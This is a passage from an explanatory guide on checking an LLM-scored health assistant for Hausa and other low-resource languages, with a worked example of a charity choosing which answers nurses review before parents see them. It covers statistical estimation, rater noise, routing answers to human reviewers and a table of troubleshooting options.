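The method saves the fewest ratings where they are hardest to get. For Hausa, where the best scorers of translated news reached correlations of about 0.4, it would save roughly a sixth of the ratings. For Portuguese–Emakhuwa, at about 0.1, it would save almost nothing. These savings are only rough estimates, because the correlations are Spearman and the formula uses Pearson. Even so, a team with correlations this low should focus on finding raters.

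Noisy ratings also limit the saving. Disagreement between raters caps a scorer's correlation with their ratings, so the largest possible saving equals the correlation between two raters. With single ratings as noisy as those from Li and colleagues' Hausa raters, even a perfect scorer could save only about 41%.

When a team compares two assistants, the relevant correlation is between the difference in the scorer's ratings of their answers to each question and the difference in people's ratings. A scorer that reflects only how hard each question is would help estimate one assistant's average, but would not help choose between two.

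Gao and colleagues tested samples of 20 to 200 rated segments, all from pairs of larger languages such as Chinese–English and Czech–Ukrainian. With few ratings, the estimates of λ and of the margin of error are unreliable, and in simulations the standard significance test too often found differences that weren't there. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to see what chance would produce, was more reliable. The algebra doesn't depend on the language or the task, so the method should carry over to health answers in Hausa. But the charity can't work out from an average of 0.65 which answers to hold back.

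### Sending cases to speakers

The most expensive option is to have a speaker of the language read the answer before the user does. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* concludes that LLM judges are generally less effective than human annotators, especially on cultural common sense, fluency and ambiguity. There seems to be little research on which answers to send to a speaker. The closest test is the WMT26 task that Garland and Berger entered, in which scorers had to pick out translations that need no further checking.

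The charity first works out how much nurse time its current threshold would require. The LLM judge accepted 56 of the 160 safe answers and 1 of the 40 unsafe ones, so nurses would check the other 143 of the 200. If parents ask 100 questions a day and each check takes five minutes, the nurses would need about six hours a day. If approved answers cover 60 of those questions and the same share of the other 40 goes to a nurse, the checks would take just under two and a half hours, which the nurses can manage (the daily figures are invented).

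The charity can't rely on low scores alone to decide which answers the nurses check, because the polished recipe with six spoonfuls of salt might score well. It therefore also sends them every new answer that mentions a dose, any answer on which its scorers strongly disagree, and a random tenth of the rest. The nurses don't see the scores, because a high one could make them read less carefully. A parent with a sick child may not be able to wait for a check, so the assistant immediately sends a short text, written by the nurses, that lists danger signs and says when to go to a clinic.

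The nurses' verdicts also provide new ratings, but the charity can't use them all in a prediction-powered estimate without weighting them, because answers that go to a nurse for a low score are worse than average. If the nurses check all of those answers and a tenth of the rest, each rating from that tenth has to count ten times.

When there are more cases than the nurses can read, lowering the threshold would save time but increase the risk to parents. Limiting the topics the assistant covers is safer.

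### Which option to try

Some problems can be fixed more easily in earlier steps, such as with a language check or the per-language offsets tested in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*. Tuning on target-language ratings is worth considering mainly when transfer is weak and there are enough ratings to set some aside for testing.

| Symptom | Try first | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer catches an error in English but misses it in the target language | Translate, then score | The translator repairs the error |
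| It misses the error in both languages | Add a reference answer, or send an approved one | The reference is wrong or doesn't fit the question |
| An LLM judge misreads what good and bad answers look like | Add rated examples that contrast the two | The examples are poorly chosen or cover only one kind of error |
| It ranks answers well, but all its scores are too high or too low | Set a threshold or offset for the language | The scorer also confuses good answers with bad ones |
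| It gives high scores to answers in the wrong language | Check the language before scoring | The identifier confuses related languages |
| Its average is wrong, but its scores correlate fairly well with ratings | Correct the average with a random sample of ratings | The team needs a verdict on each answer |
| Its scores barely correlate with ratings | Rely on human ratings | There are too few raters, so the service has to cover less |
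| It is usually right but misses rare, dangerous errors | Send risky topics to speakers, whatever the score | The reviewers have too many cases to read carefully |
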